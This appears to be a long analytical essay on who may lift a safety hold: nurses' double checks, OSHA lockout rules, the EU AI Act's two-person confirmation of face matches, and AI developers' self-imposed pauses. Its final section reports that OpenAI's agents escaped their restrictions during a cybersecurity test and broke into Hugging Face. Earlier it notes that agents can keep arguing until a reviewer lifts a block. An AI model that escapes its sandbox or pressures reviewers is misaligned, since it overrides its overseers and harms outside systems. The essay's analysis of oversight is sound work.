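This result fits poorly with the view that a second check helps only if it is independent, because only seven of the 416 voluntary checks were independent. Perhaps a nurse who is unsure about a calculation asks a specific question, and the colleague takes it more seriously than one of the day's many routine requests. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, which fits this explanation. But the voluntary checks were not randomly assigned, so the nurses who asked for them may also have been more careful in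 ways the researchers did not measure.

The Sydney study also could not show how well independent checks work, since it observed only 43 of them. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm compared with single checks. Most of the studies that compared the two had not defined independent checking or measured whether nurses did it. In one earlier simulation, seven of 21 pairs of nurses who double-checked found the planted errors, compared with two pairs in the single-check group. The difference is encouraging, though two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors.

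A randomised simulation published in March 2026 tested independent checks more directly. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs over 41 sessions. Each pair prepared some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double checks, in random order. The researchers planted errors in the sets, giving the nurses 640 opportunities to catch one.

Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors with single checks and 77.7% with independent double checks. If two equally good nurses missed errors independently of each other, a pair would catch about 89%. Double checks achieved roughly half of that possible gain over single checks, even though the procedure kept the two nurses' checks separate.

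The benefit also depended on the nurses' experience. Among nurses with at least five years of clinical work, the detection rate rose from 63.2% with single checks to 82.5% with double checks. Among less experienced nurses, it was 73.0% with single checks and 67.0% with double checks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extra check took about five minutes per set of medicines in both groups.

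One likely reason is *social loafing*, in which people put in less effort because they share a task. The less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they went first in a double check, apparently because they were less careful when they knew a colleague would look afterwards. Separate checks prevent the second nurse from copying the first, but they do not stop either nurse from relying on the other. A similar problem could weaken any veto that needs two people to lift it, if the first approver treats the second as the real safeguard. A hospital could try not telling the first nurse whether a second check will follow, although the simulation did not test that.

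## Safety locks that only the worker who placed them may remove

US factories protect the people who repair their machines with a rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that regulates workplace safety. Under the rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, a worker who services a machine cuts off its power and puts a personal lock on the switch, and only that worker is meant to remove the lock. The person who raises this veto is therefore also meant to clear it. Hospitals, by contrast, often try to make medicines safer by adding a second person to a decision.

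### From shutdown to restart

Suppose Rosa has to clean the inside of a large dough mixer. An electric motor turns its blades, and compressed air moves its lid. Under OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, Rosa is an *authorised employee*, someone who locks out a machine to service it. Tom, who normally runs the mixer, is an *affected employee*, and Rosa or the employer must tell him before the locks go on.

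Before anyone turns the mixer off, Rosa must know what kinds of energy it uses, how much of each, and how to control it. She or Tom shuts the mixer down in the usual way. Rosa then isolates it by opening the electrical disconnect switch and closing the air valve. OSHA accepts only a mechanical device that physically keeps energy from reaching the machine, so pressing the stop button isn't enough.

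Rosa puts one lock on the switch and another on the valve to keep both in the off position. Each lock must show who applied it, and nobody may use it for any other purpose. It must also be strong enough that removing it without the key takes excessive force or a tool such as bolt cutters. Only the employees doing the work may place the locks, so a supervisor can't place them for her.

A machine can still hold energy after its supply is off, so Rosa also has to release the air pressure and secure any part that could still move. OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), which introduced the rule, describes a fatal accident with a press brake, a machine that bends metal. The power had been off for ten minutes, but the heavy flywheel was still turning. Two workers were using a metal bar to turn it by hand when they lost control of the bar, which killed a colleague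 watching from a ladder.

Before she reaches inside, Rosa must then verify that the mixer is dead, for instance by pressing the start button. When she finishes, she checks that the mixer's parts are intact, that no tools remain in it, and that everyone is clear. She removes her own locks, and someone tells Tom before the mixer starts. If she needs power halfway through to test a blade, she must clear the area and remove the locks, then isolate and lock the mixer again before she continues.

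Some older switches can't take a lock, so the employer must use a *tag*, a prominent warning that nobody may operate the switch. An employer can also choose tags for a lockable switch, but must show that they protect workers as well as a lock would, perhaps with an extra measure such as taking the handle off a valve. OSHA requires employers to teach workers that tags provide no physical restraint and may create a false sense of security. A tag alone is much like the soft stop on a drug order, because anyone can ignore the warning and go ahead.

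### One lock for each worker

If a crew services the mixer, each member needs the same protection a personal lock would give. Crews commonly use a *group lockbox*. One authorised employee locks the switch and the valve and puts the keys in the box. Each worker puts a personal lock on the box when they start work and removes it when they stop, so nobody can get the keys until the last lock is off.

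Each worker can lift only their own veto. If six people are working and five have finished, the mixer stays off, however sure the five are that the job is done. Nobody can use the keys in the box to start it until all six decide to remove their locks. This is much stricter than GitHub's rule on dismissing reviews, which may let one programmer with write access remove a colleague's objection.

The authorised employee in charge of the group must be able to find out which members are still exposed to the machine. When several crews take part, one person coordinates all of them. Employers also need a procedure for shift changes, so that protection doesn't lapse during the handover. The simplest way is probably for the arriving worker to add a lock before the departing worker removes theirs.

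A forgotten lock is more likely in a larger group. If each worker had a hypothetical 1% chance of going home without removing their lock, the chance that at least one of 20 workers would do so would be about 18%.

### Why the worker in danger should decide

The lock protects Rosa mainly from people who don't know she is there. In another of the 1989 cases, a trainee was reaching into a flour mixer when a colleague pressed the wrong switch and started it. Elsewhere, a worker dusting a control room bumped a switch, and the door of an asphalt mixer closed on a man who was partly inside. Both accidents were fatal. Neither colleague meant to set the machine in motion, so these accidents had no proposer. If the power and air had been locked off, the switches would have had no effect.

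Rosa is also the best judge of when the danger to her has passed. It ends when she has taken her arms out of the mixer, which she knows and a supervisor in an office can only assume. If she lifts the veto too early, she is the one who gets hurt. An independent clearer who could remove her lock without her would know less and have less at stake, and the mixer might start with Rosa inside it.

She does save some time by cutting the procedure short, though, and production managers may want her to. 3E's *LOTO 4.0* reports testimony that Melissa Peters, a lawyer who formerly worked for California's workplace safety agency, gave to a House subcommittee in May 2026. Peters said many serious incidents happen in the grey area between normal production and full lockout, when workers feel pressure to finish a quick task such as clearing a jam without shutting everything down. (OSHA exempts some minor,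 routine servicing during production if other measures protect the worker effectively.)

This pressure mostly affects whether workers place a lock at all. OSHA's 1989 rule describes seven accidents as typical of the hazard, and none of the accounts mentions a lock. A rule about who may clear a veto only helps if the worker has raised one.

OSHA does require an authorised employee who is not using the procedure to inspect it at least once a year and go over each authorised employee's responsibilities with them. The inspection could reveal that Rosa has been skipping the air valve, but it gives the inspector no say over when she removes her locks on an ordinary day.

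### When the worker has gone home

Suppose Rosa finishes her shift and drives home with the key in her pocket. The bakery can't run the mixer until she comes back, unless the employer uses OSHA's exception for a worker who is not available to remove their own lock. The employer must have written a specific procedure for this and trained people in it beforehand, and must be able to show that it is as safe as Rosa removing the lock herself. The procedure has to include at least these steps:

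1. The employer verifies that Rosa is not at the facility.
2. The employer makes all reasonable efforts to contact her and tell her that her lock is gone.
3. The employer makes sure she knows this before she resumes work at the facility.

Verifying that Rosa is away replaces her judgement with a fact that somebody else can check, because the mixer cannot crush her while she is at home. The exception applies only when the worker is absent, so the employer cannot use it to overrule someone who is on site and refuses to remove a lock. If Rosa is there and thinks the mixer is unsafe, the employer has to talk to her.

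The employer has to inform Rosa but does not need her consent. The last step protects her if she doesn't answer the phone. Without it, she might return the next morning, assume her lock was still in place, and reach into a mixer that could start at any moment.

The exception still lets the party that wants the machine running have the lock removed. OSHA's minimum steps don't require an independent person to confirm that the worker is absent, and a mistake could be fatal if, for example, Rosa had signed out and then come back for her coat. But the conditions are specific enough for an inspector to check afterwards. GitHub's instructions for dismissing an absent reviewer's objection include no such conditions.

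### Deaths prevented and violations found

OSHA expected the rule, issued in 1989, to prevent about 122 deaths a year, along with 28,400 injuries that caused lost workdays and 31,900 that did not. These forecasts covered the whole package of locks, tags, training and inspections, so they don't separately measure the effect of letting only the worker who placed a lock remove it.

Records from two unions suggest that lockout-related deaths fell. According to *Lockout/tagout standard successful in saving lives*, deaths in the United Auto Workers' database fell by 20% a year between 1989 and 1997. The union puts the decline at 30% a year after allowing for growth in the share of auto workers exposed to the hazard. At ten steel companies in the steelworkers' database, deaths fell by 55% between 1990 and 1997, or roughly 11% a year. Neither union's figures include a comparison group, so newer machines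 or changes in the work could explain part of the decline.

Lockout violations remain common. Safety+Health's *OSHA reveals final 'Top 10' data for FY 2025* lists 2,562 violations of the lockout standard in the fiscal year ending September 2025, making it OSHA's fourth most cited standard. The total depends on which workplaces inspectors visit, so it doesn't measure how many employers break the rule. J. J. Keller's *Top 5 LOTO violations and how to avoid them* (2026) reports that inspectors most often cited the requirement to develop, document and use energy control procedures. Some employers had apparently not worked out how to shut their machines down safely.

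Responsibility can also be shared by two employers. In a case reported in its December 2025 newsletter, OSHA cited a company for 16 safety violations and proposed penalties of more than $1 million. It separately cited the temporary employment agency on the site for failing to implement lockout procedures or train workers in them, and proposed penalties of $33,100.

### Robots and locks made of software

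Many machines now have electronic controls that can hold them still without cutting the power. OSHA calls these controls, along with push buttons and selector switches, *control-circuit devices* and does not accept them as a substitute for physical isolation. When OSHA drafted the rule, it worried that the devices might fail because of a broken component, a programming error, a power surge or improper use.

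OSHA's *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2019) asked the public whether newer technology had resolved these concerns. Its questions included how a device using this technology lets workers keep control over their own safety, how the device accounts for people in the danger zone before a restart, and whether a part could fail while the system still signalled that conditions were safe.

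OSHA had already allowed one such system in 2016, when it let the steelmaker Nucor use a "trapped key" at a Connecticut plant while workers ground the rolls of a rolling mill. Electronic relays held the mill still, and only the employee with the single key could restart it. A group lockbox kept that key under the control of the exposed workers, so they still decided when the mill could run. They could also test the system by trying to start the mill. OSHA considered attempts to bypass the system and judged it as effective as a full lockout, but approved it only for that task.

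Robots make it harder to say who is in danger and when. A traditional industrial robot works behind a locked door, but newer ones may move around an area, work beside people, or be worn as exoskeletons. OSHA asked what protects a robot's software against malware and tampering, and whether the lockout standard should cover that software. Saltzer and Schroeder's search for hidden clearers applies here too, because anyone who can change the program that holds a robot still may be able to lift the veto from another building, without having to come to the machine as someone with bolt cutters would.

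The government's July 2026 agenda scheduled a proposed rule for that November, and Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* expected it to cover computer-based controls. The agenda entry, reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November*, classes the change as deregulatory and argues that it could improve both safety and efficiency. Peters told the subcommittee that sensors can often detect a worker and put a machine in a safe state faster and more reliably than a series of manual steps. That would help most with the quick jobs where workers are tempted to skip the lock.

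Adele Abrams, a lawyer and safety professional, also wants OSHA to revisit the rule, but she told 3E about a computer-based lockout that nearly killed an electrician. A contractor and its host company had misunderstood each other about a shutdown. When a crew powered down a computer system, equipment that the workers thought they had isolated came back on while the electrician was still working, even though nobody had decided to lift the veto.

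### What carries over to a reviewer of AI actions

A reviewer who blocks an AI agent needs some of the same protection as Rosa. Neither the agent nor the engineer who wants the action should be able to remove the block. The block must also cover every route to the action, as Rosa must lock both the switch and the air valve. The company should test the block before relying on it. Pressing "reject" on a harmless trial request would have exposed the n8n workflows that went ahead whichever button the person pressed.

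The case for letting the raiser clear the veto is much weaker. A reviewer who allows an agent to delete a customer database may face some blame, but the customers lose their data. Rosa is out of danger once she takes her arms out of the mixer, but the deletion remains as dangerous as when the reviewer blocked it unless something about the request or the evidence has changed. Unlike the mixer, an agent can also keep offering the reviewer new arguments for lifting the block.

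The factory rule would suit some holds on AI agents. Suppose an engineer is repairing a server by hand and places a hold so that no agent restarts it. The risk is that an agent that doesn't know about the repair will interfere, and the engineer knows best when the work is finished. The engineer should therefore be able to lift the hold without anyone else's approval. If they go home without lifting it, a colleague could follow much the same steps as Rosa's employer.

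## The EU rule that two people must confirm an identification

OSHA's lockout rule leaves the decision to restart a machine with the worker who locked it. Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, when software recognises a person from a distance, at least two people must confirm the match before anyone may act on it. This rule, Article 14(5), does not apply yet, and it doesn't cover what happens after one of the two people refuses.

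### What Article 14(5) requires

The Act sets extra requirements for AI systems that it classes as *high-risk*. Some apply to the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and others to the *deployer*, which uses it. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, which includes being able to disregard its output or stop it.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for *remote biometric identification*. The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. (Recitals are explanatory notes at the start of an EU law that courts use to interpret it, but they create no duties of their own.) The definition would cover a stadium camera that compares every visitor's face with photographs of banned fans,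 but not a phone that unlocks for its owner, since the phone only checks that someone is who they claim to be.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, prohibits the deployer from acting or making any decision based on a match until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The provider must either build measures to ensure this into the system or identify measures for the deployer to take.

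*Recital 73* allows the two people to come from the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system. It adds that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Article 12 of the Act requires those logs to identify the people who verified each match.

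The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force therefore can't exempt itself just because a second reviewer would be inconvenient. But a government can pass a law that lets its police work with one reviewer, so it sets the rules for a veto on its own officers.

Exempt police forces still face other limits. The Act bans most live identification by police in public places, and it forbids police to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. A single reviewer might satisfy that second limit.

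### When the rule starts to apply

Article 14(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards and national authorities that companies would need were not ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) found that only some member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point.

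Different dates apply to older systems. Eduverse's copy of the amended text, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, lists some of them.

| Remote identification system | When the rule applies |
|---|---|
| On the market or in use from 2 December 2027 | Immediately |
| Older, and not intended for public authorities | Only if its design changes significantly on or after 2 December 2027 |
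| Older, and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| Part of the EU's own large databases for borders, asylum and justice, and in use before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

A private stadium that installs its cameras in November 2027 could therefore avoid the two-person rule for as long as the design stays much the same.

The Commission has to issue guidelines on how to apply Article 14, but so far the European Commission (2026) has published only non-binding draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Under the draft, involving a person does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), has written a non-binding guide to Article 14 for companies.

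A European standard may settle more of what the rule leaves open. The law presumes that companies following a *harmonised standard* meet the requirements it covers. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German standards body's edition of a draft on human oversight, open for public comment until 7 October 2026. The headings in its part on remote biometric identification include technical prevention of unreviewed identifications, reviewer competence and "manual reviewer independence mechanisms". The drafters evidently think independence belongs in the requirement, although Article 14(5) does not use the word. A separate draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers logging.

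### After one verifier refuses

Suppose the stadium's system matches a visitor to a photograph of a banned fan. Elif, who operates the system, compares the two images and confirms the match. Jonas, the second verifier, thinks the jaws don't match and refuses to confirm. The stadium can't act without both confirmations, so either of them can veto the match. But the match was already blocked before either of them looked at it, and if Jonas had been on a break, it would have stayed blocked without anyone objecting.

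Ten minutes later, Jonas changes his mind. Article 14(5) does not prevent him from confirming, even without new evidence or a reason. Since Elif has already confirmed, Jonas alone can make the blocked match usable. Ben was in the same position on GitHub once Chloe had approved Ana's code. The veto is self-clearing even though the law requires two people to agree. The log may not show whether Jonas had seen a sharper image or was tired of arguing.

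If Jonas still refuses, the head of security could ask Karin instead. The text requires at least two confirmations and doesn't mention refusals, so Elif and Karin would seem to satisfy it despite Jonas's refusal. A court might object that a match isn't properly "verified" if one trained verifier has rejected it, but the wording doesn't settle this. If the practice is allowed, a manager who can keep asking new people has the same advantage as an agent that keeps resubmitting a request. If each verifier independently had a 20% chance (an invented figure) of confirming a false match, asking up to five people after Elif would produce a second confirmation 67% of the time.

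The system can also try again by itself. Article 14(5) binds the two confirmations to "that identification", so the stadium can't use them for a different visitor. But if another camera matches the same visitor half an hour later, the new match may count as a new identification, and two other verifiers could confirm it without knowing that Jonas had refused the first one.

Karin might also see Elif's answer before she gives her own. The word "separately" clearly rules out a single joint confirmation, but it could mean only that each person does their own check, or that neither knows what the other decided. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a commentary by a German technology association that also sells advice on the subject, paraphrases the rule as requiring two people to verify "independently". The logs that Recital 73 accepts as a record might not show the difference,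 because two names and two times would look the same whether Karin had studied the images or copied Elif, much like the primed double checks in the Sydney hospital.

Experiments suggest that seeing an earlier answer affects the next one. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, asked volunteers to rate how likely it was that two photographs showed the same person. Some first saw a decision that they were told came from a computer or another person. Their ratings moved towards that decision by about one step on the scale, whichever source they were given. They told matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as before, but changed how much resemblance they required.

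Hiding Elif's answer from Karin would therefore remove only part of the influence. Karin would still know the system had reported a match, because otherwise nobody would have asked her to look.

A junior guard may also find it hard to disagree if the head of security confirms first. Article 14(5) requires both people to have the necessary authority, and a guard who fears punishment for refusing arguably doesn't have it. But the text doesn't define authority, require the two to be of equal rank, or protect a verifier who refuses to confirm. Recital 73 also lets both work for the same employer.

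The operator who runs the search can also supply one of the two confirmations, so Elif can confirm a match from her own search. GitHub, by contrast, doesn't count a developer's approval of code that the same developer asked Copilot to write. If Elif's job is to catch banned fans, she may want the match to be right. Jonas would then be the only one of the two without a stake in the result, and even he may share her employer's wish to keep troublemakers out.

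The rule does not cover some mistakes. Elif and Jonas have to verify that the visitor is the person in the photograph, but not that this person should be on the list. If an employee added an ex-partner's photograph to the list, Elif and Jonas might both confirm the match honestly and correctly. The rule also does not help when the system misses a match.

### How well people check a face match

The value of two confirmations depends on how often one reviewer is wrong. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, studied a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants decided whether the person in an applicant's photograph also appeared in a short list of similar faces that the software had picked from a large database. They were wrong more than half the time for adults and more than 60% of the time for children.

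Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Highly trained facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points but still made many mistakes. These results support the Act's requirement for competence and training, but suggest that job experience is not enough. Article 14(5) sets no minimum accuracy, so a deployer could probably call its ordinary operators competent without testing them.

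Confirming an identification is hard partly because the software searches millions of photographs and returns the faces that most resemble the one in question. If the right person isn't in the database, the reviewer sees only lookalikes. Better software makes fewer false matches, but the remaining ones may be harder for a person to recognise as false.

A second opinion can improve accuracy. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips and colleagues (2018) gave specialists a difficult test with pairs of photographs. The averaged ratings of several examiners who had worked separately were much more accurate than those of a typical examiner working alone. In an average, however, an examiner who is nearly certain can outweigh a colleague with slight doubts, whereas under Article 14(5) of the EU rule that colleague can block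 the match by refusing to confirm it.

The same study found that one examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners combined. In that test, the algorithm rated pairs that other people had chosen. The stadium's system selects the pair itself because the two faces look alike, so its assessment has already been counted by the time Elif looks. The finding therefore doesn't show that the stadium could replace Jonas with its software.

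Reviewers in live operations have less time than specialists taking a test. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six trials of live facial recognition by London's Metropolitan Police. The system produced 42 matches, and police staff rejected 16 of them as not credible. Officers tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. The match was wrong for 14 of the 22 people they stopped and correct for the other eight.

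The review step did some good, since staff rejected more than a third of the matches. But almost two-thirds of the accepted matches that officers managed to check were wrong. The numbers are small and the software has improved since, so neither figure is a good estimate for a modern system. The trials also don't show whether a second, separate reviewer would have rejected many of the 14 false matches.

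### Two wrongful arrests in Detroit

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. They held him for about 30 hours. He had not been in the shop. An examiner at the Michigan State Police had run a blurred security camera image through a face-recognition system, which suggested Williams's old driving licence photograph as a possible match. The report to the Detroit police warned that the result was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.

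Detectives then put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who picked Williams. The contractor had not seen the theft in person, only the same security video. So more than one person had looked at the match and let it go forward, but none of them had added any evidence from outside the video. A line-up is a particularly weak check after a face-recognition search, because the software has already selected someone who looks like the suspect.

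It is unclear whether Article 14(5) would have prevented the arrest. The contractor probably lacked the training that the rule requires, so the police would have needed another verifier. Two trained people comparing the blurred image with the licence photograph might have refused to confirm the match, but they might equally have agreed that the images looked alike. The rule also wouldn't apply to similar police work in an EU country where the two-person requirement was considered disproportionate under national law.

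Porcha Woodruff's case began in much the same way. Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in February 2023, after a face-recognition search produced an old photograph of her and the victim picked it from a line-up. She was eight months pregnant, and the woman in the security video was not visibly pregnant. A reviewer who had to compare the whole description with the real person, rather than one photograph with another, would have had a good reason to stop the arrest. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

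Detroit settled with Williams in 2024, and its police agreed not to arrest people based on a face-recognition result alone, or on a line-up that directly follows such a result without other evidence. For this kind of mistake, requiring other evidence seems more useful than requiring a second person to confirm the match. Two people can misjudge the same poor image, whereas a phone record that places the suspect in another city doesn't depend on the image. Article 14(5) doesn't specify what verifiers must look at, and it is unclear whether comparing the two images is enough.

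The rule may even make outside evidence harder to get. Checking the stadium visitor's identity card would often show within seconds whether the match is correct, but approaching someone because of a match seems to count as acting on it. Read literally, Article 14(5) would require Elif and Jonas to confirm the match before anyone could ask for the card.

### Whether a human check mainly lends legitimacy

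The best argument for the rule is that a false match can harm an innocent person far more than a short delay harms the deployer. Someone wrongly removed from a stadium is publicly accused, and someone wrongly arrested may lose a job. The rule also prevents one careless or dishonest operator from acting on a match alone. Even reviewers as fallible as those in London would prevent some wrong stops, and an investigator could identify both reviewers from the logs and question them.

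Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such requirements can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policies, and in his view people generally can't perform the oversight that the policies expect of them. The policies still make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can point to the human reviewer, and they let agencies and software companies avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. In the stadium, the owner could answer a complaint by saying that two trained staff had confirmed the match, even if each had looked at it for only three seconds.

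This objection is strongest if the system would not be installed without the human check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reviewer lets through 60 of every 100 false matches and two reviewers let through 40. The second reviewer prevents 20 wrong stops. But if a city approves the cameras only because it is promised two reviewers, it gets 40 wrong stops instead of none. The city might also catch people who pose a real danger, so the example doesn't settle whether the cameras are worthwhile. It does show that two reviewers need to be compared with having no cameras, as well as with one reviewer.

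A supporter of the rule could reply that many organisations would buy these systems anyway, and that the Act has requirements besides human review, including accuracy, risk management and record-keeping. Green doesn't want to remove people from decisions. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its planned human oversight works, then submit both to public review. An organisation could do this and still require two confirmations.

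The Act requires less evidence than that. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this duty is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers neglects other causes of the bias, such as the setting in which people use a system. A provider's manual could warn Jonas about automation bias while his employer gives him five seconds per match. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that harmonised standards should refer to current research on the bias.

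*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checking oversight with simple checklists, which may be ineffective, and testing it with real people in many different settings, which takes a lot of resources. For Article 14(5), a checklist might check whether the log contains two names for every match. That would detect a stadium that skipped the second verifier, but not one where the second verifier always agreed.

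A more informative test would mix known false matches into the verifiers' normal work and count how many of Elif's wrong confirmations Jonas caught. The stadium would need safeguards so that nobody acted on the planted matches. The testers could also show Jonas Elif's answer in half of the cases and hide it in the rest, to measure how much it matters whether "separately" means that he can't see her answer.

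## AI developers that can lift their own safety holds

An AI developer can veto its own model. If tests suggest that the model could help people carry out cyberattacks, the developer may pause training or postpone the release until better safeguards are ready. But the developer is also the proposer, because it paid for the model and wants to sell it. When two guards check a face match, the law will at least require both to confirm it, but most holds on AI models rest on rules that the developer wrote for itself.

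Developers publish these rules in *safety frameworks*. A framework names the dangerous capabilities the developer will test for, sets a threshold for each, and lists the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a threshold. In some frameworks, the developer also promises to pause if the safeguards are missing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports capability thresholds in nine companies' policies. A threshold has little effect unless someone is responsible for judging whether a model has reached it and whether the safeguards are good enough.

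The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked clear decision authority, numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), an Oxford-led paper, argues that developers' new safety practices often fit badly with established risk management and may even undermine it.

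### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the *High* level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before release. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the *Critical* level could create an unprecedented danger, so it needs safeguards even during development.

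If tests show that a new model has reached the High level for cyberattacks, OpenAI's staff describe the test results in one report and the planned safeguards in another. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews both. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones.

The group's recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's wording has no ability to "filibuster". The group's objections are therefore advisory. Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, so a chief executive could replace members who objected too often.

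The board of directors has more power. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. A board hold would bind the chief executive. But the framework doesn't require the committee's consent before a release, so the committee has to notice a problem and act in time. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee.

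Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework. OpenAI promises to investigate, but the report does not stop a release.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. These are real limits, but the least careful company still determines how far OpenAI can go. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes that several companies have recently added similar clauses.

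OpenAI uses the same procedure for changing the framework as for releases. The advisory group reviews the proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. Unless the board steps in, the chief executive therefore makes the final decision on a hold, any exceptions to it and the rule behind it.

The framework is less clear about who is responsible once a model is on the market. If OpenAI has reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working, it is supposed to check the evidence and review the safeguards. The framework does not name anyone who must restrict or withdraw the model in the meantime. Under the general rule, that decision presumably falls to the chief executive as well.

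OpenAI also interprets the wording of its own framework. Critics accused it of releasing a model without the required protections against *misalignment* (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these protections only for models that can also act alone over long periods. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found no ambiguity.

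OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the framework mentions such autonomy when it describes the cyber risk. But the required safeguards listed beside that description include protection against misalignment without any such condition. Nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the question before the release.

Leadership can also eliminate the jobs of people who raise concerns, whereas an engineer on GitHub can't eliminate the job of a reviewer who objects. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. Those groups may do the work just as well.

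### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Under an earlier version of Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether a model had reached a threshold and whether it could go ahead. Staff could report breaches anonymously. The policy's first version, from 2023, required the board to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who can appoint some of its directors.

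Anthropic's early policy contained a conditional veto, though it already left some room for judgement. The company's position in a 2023 online discussion, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, was that the policy implicitly required a temporary pause in training more powerful models if their development outran its ability to make them safe. A later version allowed Anthropic to use interim measures if it couldn't immediately put the required safeguards in place, provided these measures reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

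Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic said the new version was meant to keep what had worked over more than two years, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

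The reasoning behind the new condition is that a pause would protect almost nobody if a less careful rival continued. The dangerous model would arrive anyway, and Anthropic would lose the income and influence that might have made the model safer.

If other developers adopt the condition, though, every one of them could truthfully say in a close race that its own pause would be pointless, even if all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. Only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all its rivals, and in a close race none does. The Future of Life Institute's index criticised version 3.0 and recommended reversing part of it.

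Anthropic added some checks in return. It now publishes Risk Reports, which, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, cover both overall risk and *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds to what already exists. Anthropic can use a report to warn that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high, even while it decides to proceed. If that decision rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the Trust must both approve it. OpenAI's exception for competition requires a public announcement but no approval from anyone outside its leadership.

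Trustees who own no shares in the company are better placed to refuse than executives who do, but it is less certain that they would. A commenter in the 2023 discussion doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice, though the commenter was an outsider writing before the Trust had much of a record.

Anthropic removed this veto without lifting a hold on any particular model. A hospital did much the same when it raised the threshold for its drug alerts. Rewriting a rule can be harder to notice than overriding it, because the developer then fully complies with the new rule. Anthropic at least published the new text and its reasons, so outsiders could compare the versions.

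### OpenAI's holds in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then placed several holds on its own work. The first holds affected *reinforcement learning* (RL), a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

| What OpenAI held | What it was waiting for | How the hold ended |
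|---|---|---|
| RL training of new models meant for release | Better isolation and wider monitoring | Training resumed after two weeks |
| Its largest planned RL run | Evidence from smaller runs about behaviour and safeguards | OpenAI started the run on August 28 |
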